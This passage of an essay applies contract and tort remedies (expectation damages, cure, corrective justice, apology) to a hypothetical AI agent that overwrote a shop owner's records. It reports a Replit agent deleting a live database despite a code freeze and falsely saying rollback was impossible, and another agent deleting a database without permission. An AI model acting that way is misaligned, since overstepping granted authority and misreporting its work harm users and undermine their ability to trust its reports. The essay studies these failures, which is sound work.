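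Mara may also hope that Friday's sale will bring in customers who stay for years, but her expectation interest depends on what performance would really have been worth to her, however confident anyone was beforehand. In an example in the *Restatement*, a landowner agrees to pay a neighbour to drill an oil well on the neighbour's land. Both expect the well to raise the value of the landowner's own land by $1,000,000. Before the landowner has paid anything, the neighbour refuses to drill, and the region later turns out to have no oil. The landowner's expectation interest is therefore zero. The same rule can favour a user with unusual tastes. If she orders a monument so ugly that it would lower the price of her house, and the builder abandons it, she can still claim the cost of having another builder finish it.

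*The Myth of Efficient Breach* (Markovits and Schwartz, 2011) argues that people who make contracts typically leave the other side free either to perform or to pay. On this view, someone who pays instead of performing breaks no promise. A deployer could make this choice explicit by offering to finish each task or pay a stated amount. Without such a term, Mara's agreement is harder to read this way, because the payment a court would order might be much less than the sale was worth to her.

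### Specific performance and cure

A court can order specific performance, which requires someone to do what they promised rather than only pay compensation. Under such an order, someone who agreed to sell a house must transfer it, and if he still refuses, the court can usually have an official sign the documents for him. The order often comes after the agreed date, so the buyer may also get money for the delay. In countries such as Germany, a claim to performance is the normal starting point. Common-law courts treat specific performance as an exception and refuse it in several kinds of case, including when money would do just as well.

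A promisee asks a court for specific performance, whereas the right to cure belongs to the party who got it wrong and usually involves no court. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, a buyer can reject goods that don't match the contract. If the delivery deadline hasn't passed, the seller may tell the buyer that he intends to cure and then deliver the right goods by the deadline. If it has passed, he gets a further reasonable time only if he had reason to think the buyer would accept the first delivery.

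These rules are a useful model, even though they cover goods and the deployer is selling Mara something closer to a service. On Wednesday the deadline is still two days away, so the deployer should have a chance to finish the move by Friday if it promptly tells her that it means to try. An agent that bought a ticket for the wrong day could likewise buy the right one at the deployer's expense, as long as the user can still travel.

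In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets a customer require a trader who performs a service badly to do it again, within a reasonable time, at the trader's cost and without significant inconvenience to her. This right to repeat performance leaves the choice of a second attempt with the user, whereas a right to cure lets the deployer try again even if Mara would rather have her money.

The right to cure has limits. In the New Jersey case *Zabriskie Chevrolet v Smith* (1968), a new car broke down less than a mile from the showroom. The dealer replaced its transmission with one from another car, but the court held that the buyer did not have to accept the repair. It reasoned that a new car is a major investment for most people, and that once their faith in it is shaken, it is no longer what they agreed to buy. Mara could object on similar grounds to a repair by the agent that had just overwritten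 her records. She would have less reason to refuse if an engineer did the work, or if the agent worked on a copy and somebody checked the result before it went live.

### When finishing the task makes things worse

A second attempt can add to the damage. Suppose the agent has a probability p of finishing the move by Friday if it presses on. Success gains Mara G dollars, and failure costs her a further L dollars beyond what she has already lost. On average, pressing on is worthwhile only if

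p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means that p > L / (G + L)

For Mara, G is the $4,000 from the sale. If another failure would wipe out the traces of her recent orders, nobody could re-enter them for $300. L is then the $900 that re-entering them would have saved, and the agent needs a chance of success above about 18%. If a failure would also corrupt customer records worth another $11,100, L rises to $12,000 and the agent needs a chance above 75%.

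The agent can bring L close to zero by first copying the damaged files and the backup to a safe place and then working only on copies. Even a small chance of saving the sale may then justify an attempt. But the agent should not be the only one to estimate p, because it has just misjudged the same job. Time also matters, because the old system stays down while everyone works on the new one.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a reason to expect agents to press on too readily. When an employer can measure one part of a job but not another, rewarding the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. They cite research on a car repair shop that paid mechanics for completed repairs, which led the mechanics to mislead customers about what needed repairing. Checking whether an agent completed a task is much easier than checking whether it took proper care of everything else along the way, so a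 developer who trains an agent mainly on completed tasks may get one that treats its own mistake as an obstacle to finishing.

Pressing on can also take an agent beyond its authority. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to get past a login problem so it could continue its work, and nobody had given it permission to delete anything. Smaller cases are less clear. A user who lets an agent spend $200 on a train ticket has not obviously agreed to a second ticket at $350, even if the second is the one she wanted. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of the law on human agents, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what its principal has said or done that she wants it to act that way. What she wanted before the mistake may be poor evidence of what she wants after it, so the agent should ask before it spends more of her money.

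The user may also have dropped the goal. If she missed her meeting because of the wrong ticket and held it by phone instead, a ticket for the right day is now useless to her. In *Rockingham County v Luten Bridge Co* (1929), an American county ordered a bridge, then gave up the road that was to lead to it and told the builder to stop. The company had spent about $1,900 by then. It finished the bridge anyway and claimed over $18,000, but the court held that it could not add to its claim by building something its customer no longer wanted. In *White and Carter v McGregor* (1961), a Scottish garage ordered advertisements on litter bins and cancelled the same day. The advertising firm displayed them for three years anyway, but the House of Lords was more generous and, by three votes to two, let the firm claim the full price.

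In both cases the customer had broken the contract and the firm that carried on had done nothing wrong. An agent that has just harmed its user has a much weaker claim to carry on against her wishes. Mara may still want the move more than anything else, so it would go too far to make every agent abandon its original task after causing harm, as one proposal for AI systems would. But if she has hired a contractor by Wednesday afternoon and withdrawn the agent's access, she has locked it out, as the employer did in the example of the boxes. The agent then has no duty to finish, and if it found another way in, it could overwrite the contractor's work as well.

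## Why repair is owed, and what restoration and money leave out

Restoring Mara's records, paying for her lost orders and finishing the move all use the deployer's time or money. Philosophers of private law disagree about why whoever caused a loss should bear that burden, and their answers affect which remedy they would choose. They also disagree about whether a wrongdoer owes the victim anything more once she has her property and money back.

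### Corrective justice

Fuller and Perdue took their distinction between corrective and distributive justice from Aristotle. Distributive justice concerns how to divide something among several people, while corrective justice concerns whether to reverse something that has passed between two people. Gardner (2011), in *What is Tort Law For?*, explains the contrast in Aristotle's mathematical terms, with distributive justice as division and corrective justice as addition and subtraction. If two traders have ten coins each and one takes three from the other, they have thirteen and seven. A judge should move three coins back, without asking which trader is poorer or more deserving.

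Mara's case doesn't fit this arithmetic very well. The overwriting cost her $1,200 in orders, but the deployer gained nothing that a judge could return to her. In *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice* (2000), the legal theorist Ernest Weinrib avoids this problem by starting from rights instead of quantities. He treats the two parties as the doer and the sufferer of a single injustice. Mara has a right that others not destroy her records, the deployer has the matching duty, and the injustice is the breach of both. The remedy must undo that injustice as far as possible, and damages express it as a sum of money.

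This explains why a particular defendant pays a particular claimant. Deterrence doesn't explain why the money should go to Mara instead of a charity, since a fine might deter careless deployers just as well as damages do. Weinrib accepts only justifications that apply to both parties at once.

The same principle limits what Mara can claim. Suppose the deployer saved $50,000 by skipping the tests that would have caught the bug. On Weinrib's view, Mara has no claim to the savings, because they were never hers to make, though some lawyers have proposed that a wrongdoer should hand over any gain he would not have made without the wrong. If the deployer had sold her customer list, she would have a much better claim to the price, since an owner's rights include the chance to profit from what she owns.

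Weinrib also denies that a remedy is a chance to decide what would be best overall for the future. An agent might calculate that Mara would gain more from $300 of advertising than from having her orders re-entered. The advertising might be good for her, but it would not repair what the agent did.

The American judge Richard Posner objected that corrective justice explains nothing, because it only names the familiar practice of courts making wrongdoers pay for losses. His own explanation was that this practice makes society richer. Gardner dislikes that answer but thinks it is fair to ask why wrongdoers should pay. One could treat every loss as a new problem and ask who is best able to bear it, whoever caused it, so someone who thinks the wrongdoer should bear it has to say why.

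### The continuity thesis

Gardner's answer is called the continuity thesis, and his main example comes from the philosopher Neil MacCormick. A father promises to take his children to the beach today. A student of his then gets into serious trouble, only the father can help, and it takes all day. He was right to break his promise, but most people would say he should take the children tomorrow if he can, even though he promised nothing about tomorrow. Gardner explains this as follows:

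1. A duty requires a particular act, which a person either does or doesn't do. Once today is over, nobody can take the children to the beach today.
2. The duty rests on reasons, such as sparing the children disappointment. Unlike a duty, a reason can be partly satisfied.
3. Those reasons don't disappear when someone fails to do his duty.
4. They now count in favour of whatever would satisfy them best among the things he can still do.
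5. If they were strong enough to create the first duty, they are also strong enough, other things being equal, to create a duty to do the next best thing.

The argument also applies to duties that don't come from promises. A driver who has injured a pedestrian can no longer avoid injuring her. But if one reason not to injure people is that injuries make their lives worse, he can still act on that reason by paying her medical bills and lost wages.

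In Mara's case, the agent should have kept her records safe and finished the move because she needed the records to send out her orders and the new system to hold the sale. On Wednesday, someone can still satisfy both reasons almost completely by re-entering the orders and finishing the move by Friday. Paying her $5,200 would satisfy them less well, because her customers would still have no parcels and she would have no new system. The thesis therefore tends to favour restoration or late performance over money while either is possible. Money is acceptable under the thesis when it serves the original reason equally well, as a refund of an overpaid fare does.

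Sometimes the next best thing is a substitute for what was promised, rather than money. Gardner suggests taking the children to the ice rink if there is no sunny day soon. Similarly, an agent that failed to buy the last train ticket could book a coach if the user only needs to arrive by noon. To find the next best thing, the agent has to know why the user wanted the ticket.

Gardner considers why, if all this is right, courts usually award money for torts. Some of his reasons are practical. A court can easily check that the defendant has paid, can take the money from the defendant's bank account if he refuses, and doesn't have to make people who have fallen out work together. These are good reasons for a court to prefer money, but they don't show that money is the best substitute for what the victim lost.

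Steel's *Compensation and Continuity* (2020) identifies three things that might continue after a wrong: the duty, the victim's right, or the reasons behind them. It argues that all three versions are defensible. Gardner holds the third because he thinks going to the beach tomorrow is a different act from going today, so the duty to do it must be a different duty. The choice could matter to Mara because, if her right to the move continues, the deployer would presumably need her consent to give her something else, however well it served her purposes.

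### Does the wrong itself matter?

The main objection to the continuity thesis is that it ignores how wrongdoing helps create the duty to repair. Suppose an engineer at a neighbouring firm could re-enter Mara's orders for $300. If the only reason to do it is that she needs her records, that reason applies to the engineer as much as to the deployer, yet nobody thinks the engineer has to do it. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends the thesis against this objection.

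Gardner's supporters can reply that everyone has a duty not to destroy Mara's records, and that the engineer has kept it, so only the deployer has a failure to make up for. This seems to explain well who must repair the damage, but it is less convincing about how much they must do. Leaving a file alone costs nothing, and a reason strong enough to require that may not be strong enough to require someone to spend $300, let alone $5,000. Most people expect whoever did the damage to accept a larger burden than the original duty imposed, and the natural explanation is that whoever did it acted wrongly.

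But a person can owe repair even when he acted rightly, as the father did. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910), a crew sensibly kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. A Minnesota court made the ship's owner pay. Gardner takes the case to show that people owe damages even for justified wrongs. Steel (2026), in *Compensation for Permissible Harm*, proposes that such a payment is a fair price for an exceptional permission to use another person's resources in a way that harms her.

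Suppose an agent that looks after several shops erases Mara's archive because it urgently needs the space to rescue another shop's records from a failing disk. Even if that was the right decision, both explanations support paying her for the archive.

### Civil recourse

The American legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky offer a rival account of tort law, called civil recourse theory, in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). They argue that a wrong gives the victim a power to demand redress from the wrongdoer through the courts. The state owes her this power because it forbids her to take redress by force. She can use it, settle for less or do nothing. Corrective justice, by contrast, starts from the wrongdoer's duty to repair, which exists even if the victim never complains.

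The difference affects when a deployer should act. On the corrective view, it should start repairing Mara's records as soon as it learns of the damage. If civil recourse were the only basis for repair, it could wait for her to complain, much as the agent under tau-bench's airline policy offers nothing until a customer asks. That would reward concealment, because people can't demand redress for damage they don't know about. But Goldberg and Zipursky are explaining what courts do, and they can agree that a decent company pays without being sued.

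Their theory is more helpful on who controls the remedy. If redress belongs to the victim, she can decide what form it takes or whether she wants it at all. Mara might give up some old orders to save the sale, or forgive a small mistake to keep a good working relationship. An agent that repairs the damage without telling her takes those choices away.

### Whether an agent can owe anything

All these theories apply only to someone who can have duties. Philosophers disagree about whether any software could, and the law does not currently treat an AI agent as a person. If the agent cannot have duties, it has not wronged Mara any more than a failing disk would have. The deployer, or perhaps the developer, is then the doer in Weinrib's relationship between doer and sufferer, and Mara's power to demand redress is against that party.

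The agent can still carry out the repair. Gardner points out that another person can sometimes fulfil a wrongdoer's duty on his behalf, as when an insurer pays for the damage a driver caused, though he admits that it is hard to explain exactly how this works. If an insurer can do this, an agent that re-enters Mara's orders can presumably fulfil the deployer's duty even if it has no duty of its own. A designer therefore doesn't have to decide whether agents are morally responsible before instructing them to repair damage.

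It is harder to say what the deployer owes if nobody was at fault. Suppose it tested the agent thoroughly and supervised it sensibly, and the agent overwrote the records anyway. Mara might lose a negligence claim, because negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. She might still have a contract claim, since a company can break a promise without being careless. Some corrections don't depend on a wrong. If Mara accidentally paid the deployer's fee twice, the deployer would have to return the second payment even though it did nothing wrong in receiving it. Beyond cases like these, a theory based on wrongdoing gives the deployer little reason to pay. The reason would have to be something else, such as that the deployer profits from the agent and can spread the cost of rare accidents among its customers.

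### What an apology adds

Suppose that by Friday the deployer has recovered every order, paid Mara for her time and finished the new system. Gardner thinks that even after a very good repair, some of the original reasons can no longer be satisfied. Nobody can change the fact that the agent overwrote her records. These reasons become reasons for regret. Gardner doesn't count expressing that regret as further repair, and he sees little use in involving the law, because it cannot feel sorry on the wrongdoer's behalf. An insurer cannot do so either.

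*The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice* (Bennett, 2026) makes apology central to corrective justice. Bennett asks what European governments should do now about the mass enslavement their predecessors carried out. Critics conclude that corrective justice can't apply, because the enslaved people are dead and nobody can work out how well off each descendant would otherwise have been. Bennett replies that they have confused corrective justice with compensation, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for setting a wrong right. If compensation were necessary, someone who destroyed his victim so completely that nobody was left to compensate would owe nothing. It isn't sufficient because returning a victim to her former position doesn't address the fact that she was wronged.

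Bennett's main example is a young man called Bryson. He and his friends keep a neighbourhood awake with a noisy party, trample gardens and break fences. The residents have already made the repairs by the time he sees them in the pub. He climbs on a table, says he was one of the people responsible, and admits that he has no money and can't give anyone back their night's sleep. He offers to work in their gardens, and says that if nobody accepts he will trim their hedges anyway.

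The hedge-trimming doesn't repair anything Bryson damaged. Bennett says Bryson has a penitential obligation, which is a duty to disown the wrong by doing something burdensome, normally for the victim's benefit. Bennett compares an apology to carrying a coffin at a funeral. Both are symbolic acts that mark something too important to ignore, and people have reason to perform them even when they change nothing else. A full apology includes saying sorry, making amends and committing to reform.

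On this view, a benefit can be insulting if the giver won't admit responsibility. Air Canada's $200 coupon may have seemed insulting to Jake Moffatt, since the airline was still denying that it owed a refund. If Mara's deployer admitted its mistake and sent an engineer to help her through Friday's sale for free, that would mean something even if her records were already complete.

Bennett's model is less helpful in deciding how much is owed. It requires amends proportionate to the wrong, and if an agent has already corrected a ticket, a short apology from the deployer is surely enough. The model also applies only to those at fault, so a deployer that took proper care would owe Mara no penance, even though she would have lost just as much. If a government can inherit obligations from its predecessors of centuries ago, as Bennett thinks, it would be odd to deny that a company can be penitent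 and apologize for its own recent conduct.

### Are chatbot apologies empty?

An AI agent can apologize in seconds. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot Apologies*, argue that such apologies are empty. One of the three began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer on another day had cost $130. Without first asking what the question was, Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood the frustration and wanted to help make things right.

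They compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, including accepting responsibility, acknowledging the particular harm, feeling appropriate emotions and committing to reform. A recorded message that apologizes for keeping callers on hold has almost none of them, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot does no better. However, plenty of sincere human apologies also fall short of Smith's ideal, so they give further reasons for thinking that chatbots cannot apologize at all:

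- Apologizing is an act, like a judge's giving a verdict, and it requires a speaker who believes that she herself did wrong. A chatbot uses the word "I" because its training text was full of it.
- An apology asks the victim to trust a commitment to behave better. That requires an agent that can make plans and maintain relationships, and many chatbots kept nothing from one conversation to the next.
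- Chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not they have made a mistake.

They also consider whether users could usefully pretend the apologies are real. People can point out a star by reference to Orion's belt without believing there is a hunter in the sky, because the pretence directs attention to something real. Similarly, a user can pretend a chatbot's statements are testimony and then check them. But pretending its apology is sincere only adds detail to an imaginary speaker.

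The examples date from 2023 and 2024, and the point about memory has weakened since then because many agents now keep information between sessions. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that it is also disputed whether language models have beliefs. Their point about indiscriminate apologies is the most useful for a designer because it doesn't depend on what a model is. They concede that apologies could carry information if models apologized more strongly for more serious mistakes and didn't apologize when they had made no mistake.

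Their argument allows for an agent that reports its errors truthfully. Suppose Mara's agent had written on Monday that it had overwritten the live order records at 2:14 p.m., that Sunday's backup was intact and that it had stopped making changes. Mara could have checked each statement and started recovering two days earlier. Adding that the agent was deeply sorry would not have helped her. Such a report meets some of Smith's requirements for an apology, because it tells the person affected what happened and what harm was done, and the agent doesn't have to feel anything to write it.

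An explanation is harder for an agent to provide. If the system keeps a log, the agent can list the commands it ran, but its account of why it ran them may be plausible but made up. The deployer should check that account against the log before giving it to Mara as the cause.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit apologized lavishly to a user but gave him false information. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, was using the agent to write an application. It deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that it should change nothing without permission. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the agent admitted to a catastrophic error of judgement and said it had violated his explicit trust and instructions.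 When he asked, it rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Fortune reported that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known its recovery options. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes, but this described the development environment, and the agent had deleted a live database. An honest answer would have been that a rollback might work and was worth trying.

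The agent's apology was worded better than most. It accepted blame, named the instructions it had broken and did not play down the damage. But Lemkin most needed to know whether he could get his data back, and the agent got that wrong. The remorse may have made the false statement more credible, since people don't usually expect someone who is confessing to be wrong about how bad the damage is.

The apology didn't predict later conduct either. Lemkin had the agent working again on July 19, and by his account it broke another code freeze on July 20. An assurance that something won't happen again is worth little unless whoever gives it can change what happens next, as Replit could. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development and live databases separate, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which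 the agent could only plan. He also promised Lemkin a refund, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

The agent and the deployer are therefore suited to different parts of the response. The agent is often first to know what it did, so it should report the facts and say how sure it is about recovery. The deployer is better suited to accept responsibility, apologize and promise reform, because it can keep its promises and the user can hold it to them.

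### Moral repair

Wong and Rieder (2025) also argue in *When Algorithms Fail* that undoing a harmful decision isn't enough. Their case is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to set grades in 2020 after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It affected students in Bangladesh who were taking British qualifications. Ofqual dropped the algorithm after protests, but the episode did lasting harm to the students and their teachers.

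Wong and Rieder draw on the philosopher Margaret Walker's idea of moral repair, which aims to restore trust between people after a wrong. In their account, repair begins by identifying those responsible, who may include the developer, the deployer and whoever authorized the system's use. They should acknowledge the harm and address it through compensation and reversed decisions, but also through apologies and assurances that it won't recur. The community should reaffirm the standards the system violated. Repair also aims to restore people's confidence that others will respect those standards, rebuild their hope that the people in charge deserve trust, and reconnect wrongdoers with those they harmed.

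This would be far too elaborate for an overpaid fare, but it fits Mara's case better. After her records come back, she may check every order by hand for months because she no longer trusts the system. No refund or backup will restore that trust, but evidence might, such as a clear account of the fault and a demonstration that the agent can no longer write to live records without her approval.

### What companies do after AI causes harm

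Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied how often responses like these occur. They used all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation. They developed their categories from a random 200 of the 671 incidents that had led to something more concrete than statements. They then had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, classify the responses in the full set. On a test sample of 200 incidents, the model agreed with human coders 87% of the time about what someone had done and 79% about who had done it.

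They grouped the responses under four goals. One incident can count toward several.

| Goal | Responses that count | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Public protest; statements by those responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations; lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy | Fines and other penalties; compensation | 15% |
| Reform | Redesigning or withdrawing a product; changing laws or policies | 28% |

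The figure for acknowledgement overstates how often anyone admitted a mistake. Its largest component is public statements by those responsible, which were found in 541 incidents and include denials. For example, after a crash involving its driving software, Tesla released vehicle logs that suggested the driver was to blame. The figure for remedy also overstates what victims received, because it includes fines, which usually go to the government.

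Only 65 incidents, about 6%, involved compensation. AI companies provided it in 53 of these. Most of the other payers were government bodies or people and organizations that had used an AI system harmfully. AI companies made public statements in 489 incidents, about nine times the number in which they provided compensation.

These counts are rough. The model's error rate was large compared with the small share of incidents involving compensation, and the repository relies mostly on news reports, which rarely cover small repairs and refunds. Many of the incidents also concern things like facial recognition and faked images, where there is no earlier state that software could restore.

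The payments that Xiao and colleagues describe range from €3,800, which a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur over damaging autocomplete suggestions, to $10.5 million in relief from two background-check companies that supplied inaccurate reports. Companies, lawyers and courts usually decided whether to pay and how much, and the people harmed had little say.

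## How the law chooses between remedies

If Mara took the deployer to court and won, a judge would have to choose whether to make it repair her records, finish the move or pay her. Legal systems differ on which remedy should come first, but they all allow exceptions, which are so similar that the systems often arrive at the same remedy.

### Starting with money

Common-law courts award money by default. Under the adequacy rule, a judge orders a remedy in kind only if damages would be inadequate. The usual test is whether the claimant could buy a replacement. In *Cohen v Roche* (1927), an English judge refused to make an auctioneer hand over eight Hepplewhite chairs because he considered them ordinary articles of commerce. Courts treat each piece of land as unique, so they routinely order its transfer. Ordinary goods can become irreplaceable during a shortage. In *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum*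 (1974), a supplier tried to cut off a chain of filling stations during the oil crisis. The judge ordered the supplier to keep delivering for the time being because the stations could not get petrol anywhere else.

Damages may also be inadequate because the law would award too little. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a man transferred his coal business to his nephew, who promised to pay the man's widow £5 a week but stopped after one payment. She sued on behalf of her husband's estate, which had lost nothing, so damages would probably have been nominal. The House of Lords ordered the nephew to keep his promise. In *AB v CD* (2014), a contract barred claims for lost profits, and the English Court of Appeal treated this as a reason to grant a temporary injunction. So if a deployer's terms bar Mara from claiming the profit from her sale, she may find it easier to get an order.

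Stackpoole defends a narrow form of the adequacy rule, under which a court should refuse an order if damages would serve the claimant's legitimate interests equally well and the order would restrict the defendant's freedom more. Some lawyers would prefer judges to ask what is just in all the circumstances. Stackpoole objects that this test gives judges no independent standard and leaves too much to their own moral and political values.

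After studying more than 1,400 decisions, Laycock (1990) argued in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* that the rule rarely decides cases. An injury is "irreparable" if damages cannot adequately repair it. Money seldom replaces exactly what someone lost, unless she can buy the same thing on an open market, as with grain or shares, so a judge who wants to grant an order can nearly always find damages inadequate. Judges who refuse an order usually have another reason, such as hardship to the defendant, and cite the rule as well. Laycock wanted them to weigh those other reasons openly. He made an exception for temporary orders before a trial, when a judge does not yet know who is right and has good reason to ask whether the claimant can wait. The rule still matters in cases like Mara's, because she needs help by Friday.

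The US Supreme Court has since made the rule harder to dismiss. *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (2015) counts eleven cases over about fifteen years in which the Court entrenched it, perhaps without intending to. The best known is *eBay v MercExchange* (2006), which requires patent owners to show that damages are inadequate before they can get an injunction. Owners who only license their patents have found this difficult. Laycock may still be right about the way many judges reason, but lawyers in US federal courts have to take the rule seriously.

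### Starting with repair

German law, by contrast, starts with restoring the no-harm position in kind. Under section 249 of the Civil Code, a person who owes damages must restore the position that would exist if the harmful event had not happened. According to the comparative-law encyclopedia Max-EuP 2012, the Code's sections on damages are general rules, whereas the French and Italian codes contain only rudimentary ones.

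Several exceptions replace restoration with money. The owner of a damaged thing can demand the cost of repair and arrange it herself. She can also keep the money and leave the thing unrepaired, although she then gets no value-added tax. In other cases she can set a reasonable deadline for restoration, warn that she will refuse it afterwards, and claim money once the deadline has passed. Section 251 also requires money where restoration is impossible or insufficient, and lets the person liable choose money where restoration would be disproportionately expensive. A German driver with a dented door therefore usually receives money, as an English driver does.

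International law also puts restoration first, calling it "restitution". In the *Chorzów Factory* case (1928), Germany complained that Poland had unlawfully taken over a nitrate factory. The Permanent Court of International Justice said that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act. This meant restitution in kind or, if that was impossible, a sum of equal value, plus damages for any remaining loss. Germany had already stopped asking for the factory back, and the two governments settled before the court fixed a sum.

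The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, turned this approach into articles on state responsibility in 2001. Articles 34 to 37 set out three forms of reparation. A state must first make restitution, unless this is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. It must then pay for any remaining damage, including provable lost profits. For injuries that neither can make good, it owes satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. In the *Pulp Mills* case (2010), Uruguay had authorized a mill on a shared river without first following the agreed procedure for informing Argentina. The International Court of Justice refused to order the mill's removal because Uruguay had not broken its environmental duties. The court ruled that its declaration of the breach was sufficient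 satisfaction.

Under EU consumer law, the first remedy is usually to give buyers what they were promised. Under a 2019 directive, a shopper whose new washing machine is faulty can first ask for a repair or a replacement. She can usually get a lower price or a refund only if the seller refuses to fix the fault or fails to do so within a reasonable time, or if the fault is so serious that she need not wait. A companion directive sets a similar order for digital services but lets the supplier choose how to correct the fault. A third directive, due to apply from July 31, 2026, encourages repair by adding a year to the seller's liability when a consumer chooses it.

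Legal systems that put repair first differ in the position they aim for. *Chorzów*, like the German Code, describes the position the injured party would be in if the harm had not happened. Article 35 defines restitution more narrowly, as a return to the situation before the wrongful act, and leaves compensation to cover what would have happened since. The seller of a washing machine that never worked has to supply the working machine it promised, because the machine has no earlier state worth restoring.

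### When putting it right costs too much

All these systems make an exception for disproportionate cost, and building disputes show most clearly how judges apply it. In *Jacob & Youngs v Kent* (1921, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Expectation Damages and Limits*), a builder sued for the last $3,483.46 owed on a country house that had cost more than $77,000. The contract called for pipe made in Reading, but through a subcontractor's oversight much of it came from other factories, and most of it was already inside the walls. Judge Cardozo said that an owner normally gets the cost of completing the work as agreed, but gets only the difference in value if that cost is "grossly and unfairly out of proportion to the good to be attained". Here the difference was little or nothing, so the builder recovered the money he was owed.

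Three of the seven judges dissented, arguing that the owner had asked for Reading pipe and was entitled to it even if his reason was a whim. The majority also relied on the builder's innocence, and Cardozo warned that someone who broke a contract wilfully could not expect the same mercy.

The owner's purpose can make an expensive correction worthwhile. In *Lyon v Belosky Construction*, a later New York case in the same collection, a builder centred a roof over the library of a custom-built house instead of the living room. The court upheld an award of $73,182.66, based on the cost of replacing the roof. The owners, two sisters, cared a great deal about the house's appearance and had agreed to pay more than its market value.

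The Supreme Court of Oklahoma's *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal and Mining Co* (1962) shows how badly the test can serve such people. Willie and Lucille Peevyhouse let a company mine coal on their farm, and the company promised to do certain restoration work afterwards. It mined the coal but did none of the work, which would have cost about $29,000 and raised the farm's value by $300. The jury awarded $5,000. The court cut this to $300 by five votes to four, reasoning that the restoration was incidental to the main purpose of the lease and that few owners would pay $29,000 for a $300 improvement.

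Justice Irwin, dissenting, pointed out that the couple had refused to sign without the restoration clause and that the company could have estimated the cost beforehand. He preferred a Minnesota case, *Groves v John Wunder Co*, in which the court allowed $60,000 for similar work on land that would have been worth only $12,160 afterwards. Both results are hard to accept, because the Peevyhouses lost almost everything they had bargained for and the Minnesota owner could have kept the $60,000 and left the land as it was.

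In *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995), the House of Lords approved an award between the full cost of rebuilding and nothing. Mr Forsyth ordered a swimming pool with a maximum depth of 7 feet 6 inches. The finished pool was 6 feet 9 inches at its deepest and 6 feet where people would dive. It was safe for diving and worth as much as the pool he had ordered. Making it deeper would have meant demolishing and rebuilding it for £21,560, and the trial judge was not satisfied that he intended to do so. The judge awarded him £2,500 for loss of amenity, meaning the enjoyment he had missed.

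The Court of Appeal raised this to the full £21,560, but the House of Lords restored the smaller sum. Lord Jauncey thought that giving Forsyth the cost of a new pool while he kept a serviceable one would be a gratuitous benefit. Lord Bridge thought the argument for the larger award was flawed because it started from a loss that nobody could measure economically and ended with the cost of building work that would never happen. Lord Mustill explained that Forsyth should still get something because people often value a promise at more than it adds to the price of their property, an excess that economists call the consumer surplus. If courts ignored it, a builder could disregard the customer's wishes whenever they made no difference to the property's price.

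| Case | Cost of putting it right | Loss in market value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacob & Youngs* | Great, but not calculated | Little or nothing | Builder gets the unpaid $3,483.46 |
| *Peevyhouse* | About $29,000 | $300 | Owners get $300 |
| *Ruxley* | £21,560 | Nothing | Owner gets £2,500 |

A sum like the £2,500 in *Ruxley* would have suited the Peevyhouses much better than $300. A similar award would suit a user whose agent moved ten years of notes into a new program but lost the colours she used to sort them. If redoing the move would cost far more than the colours are worth to her, the deployer can reasonably leave it undone, but she has still lost something she asked for.

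Courts differ on when an owner can recover repair costs that exceed the property's value. In *Darbishire v Warran* (1963), a driver spent £192 repairing a much-loved old car, more than twice its market value, and the English Court of Appeal limited the driver's compensation to that value. German courts allow repair costs of up to 130% of the cost of replacing a car if the owner actually repairs it and keeps using it. The German Code is more generous for injured animals. A vet's bill is not disproportionate merely because it greatly exceeds the animal's value, so a person who injures a mongrel may have to pay for its treatment even if another dog would cost much less.

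A similar dispute about floor tiles reached the EU's Court of Justice in *Weber and Putz* (2011). Mr Weber had paid €1,382.27 for tiles and had laid most of them before he noticed faint shadows. Replacing them would have cost €5,830.57, including labour. The court held that a seller who replaces faulty tiles must also remove the old ones and lay the new ones, or pay for that work. National courts could, however, limit the payment to a proportionate amount, and the German court set this payment at €600. Since the 2019 directive, a seller can refuse both repair and replacement if the cost would be disproportionate, and the buyer must then choose between a price reduction and returning the goods.

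### Hardship and the reversed trades

An order can also be too harsh because circumstances have changed since the wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and a company called B2C2 traded there using a computer program. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems left the exchange with few offers. B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the rate earlier that day, according to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020). B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin, then worth roughly $3.7 million. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades without B2C2's consent.

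B2C2 sued, and Quoine's main defence was that a mistake had made the trades void or at least open to cancellation (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). Most of the judges rejected this because B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake when he wrote the program. One judge dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw such prices would have realized that something had gone badly wrong.

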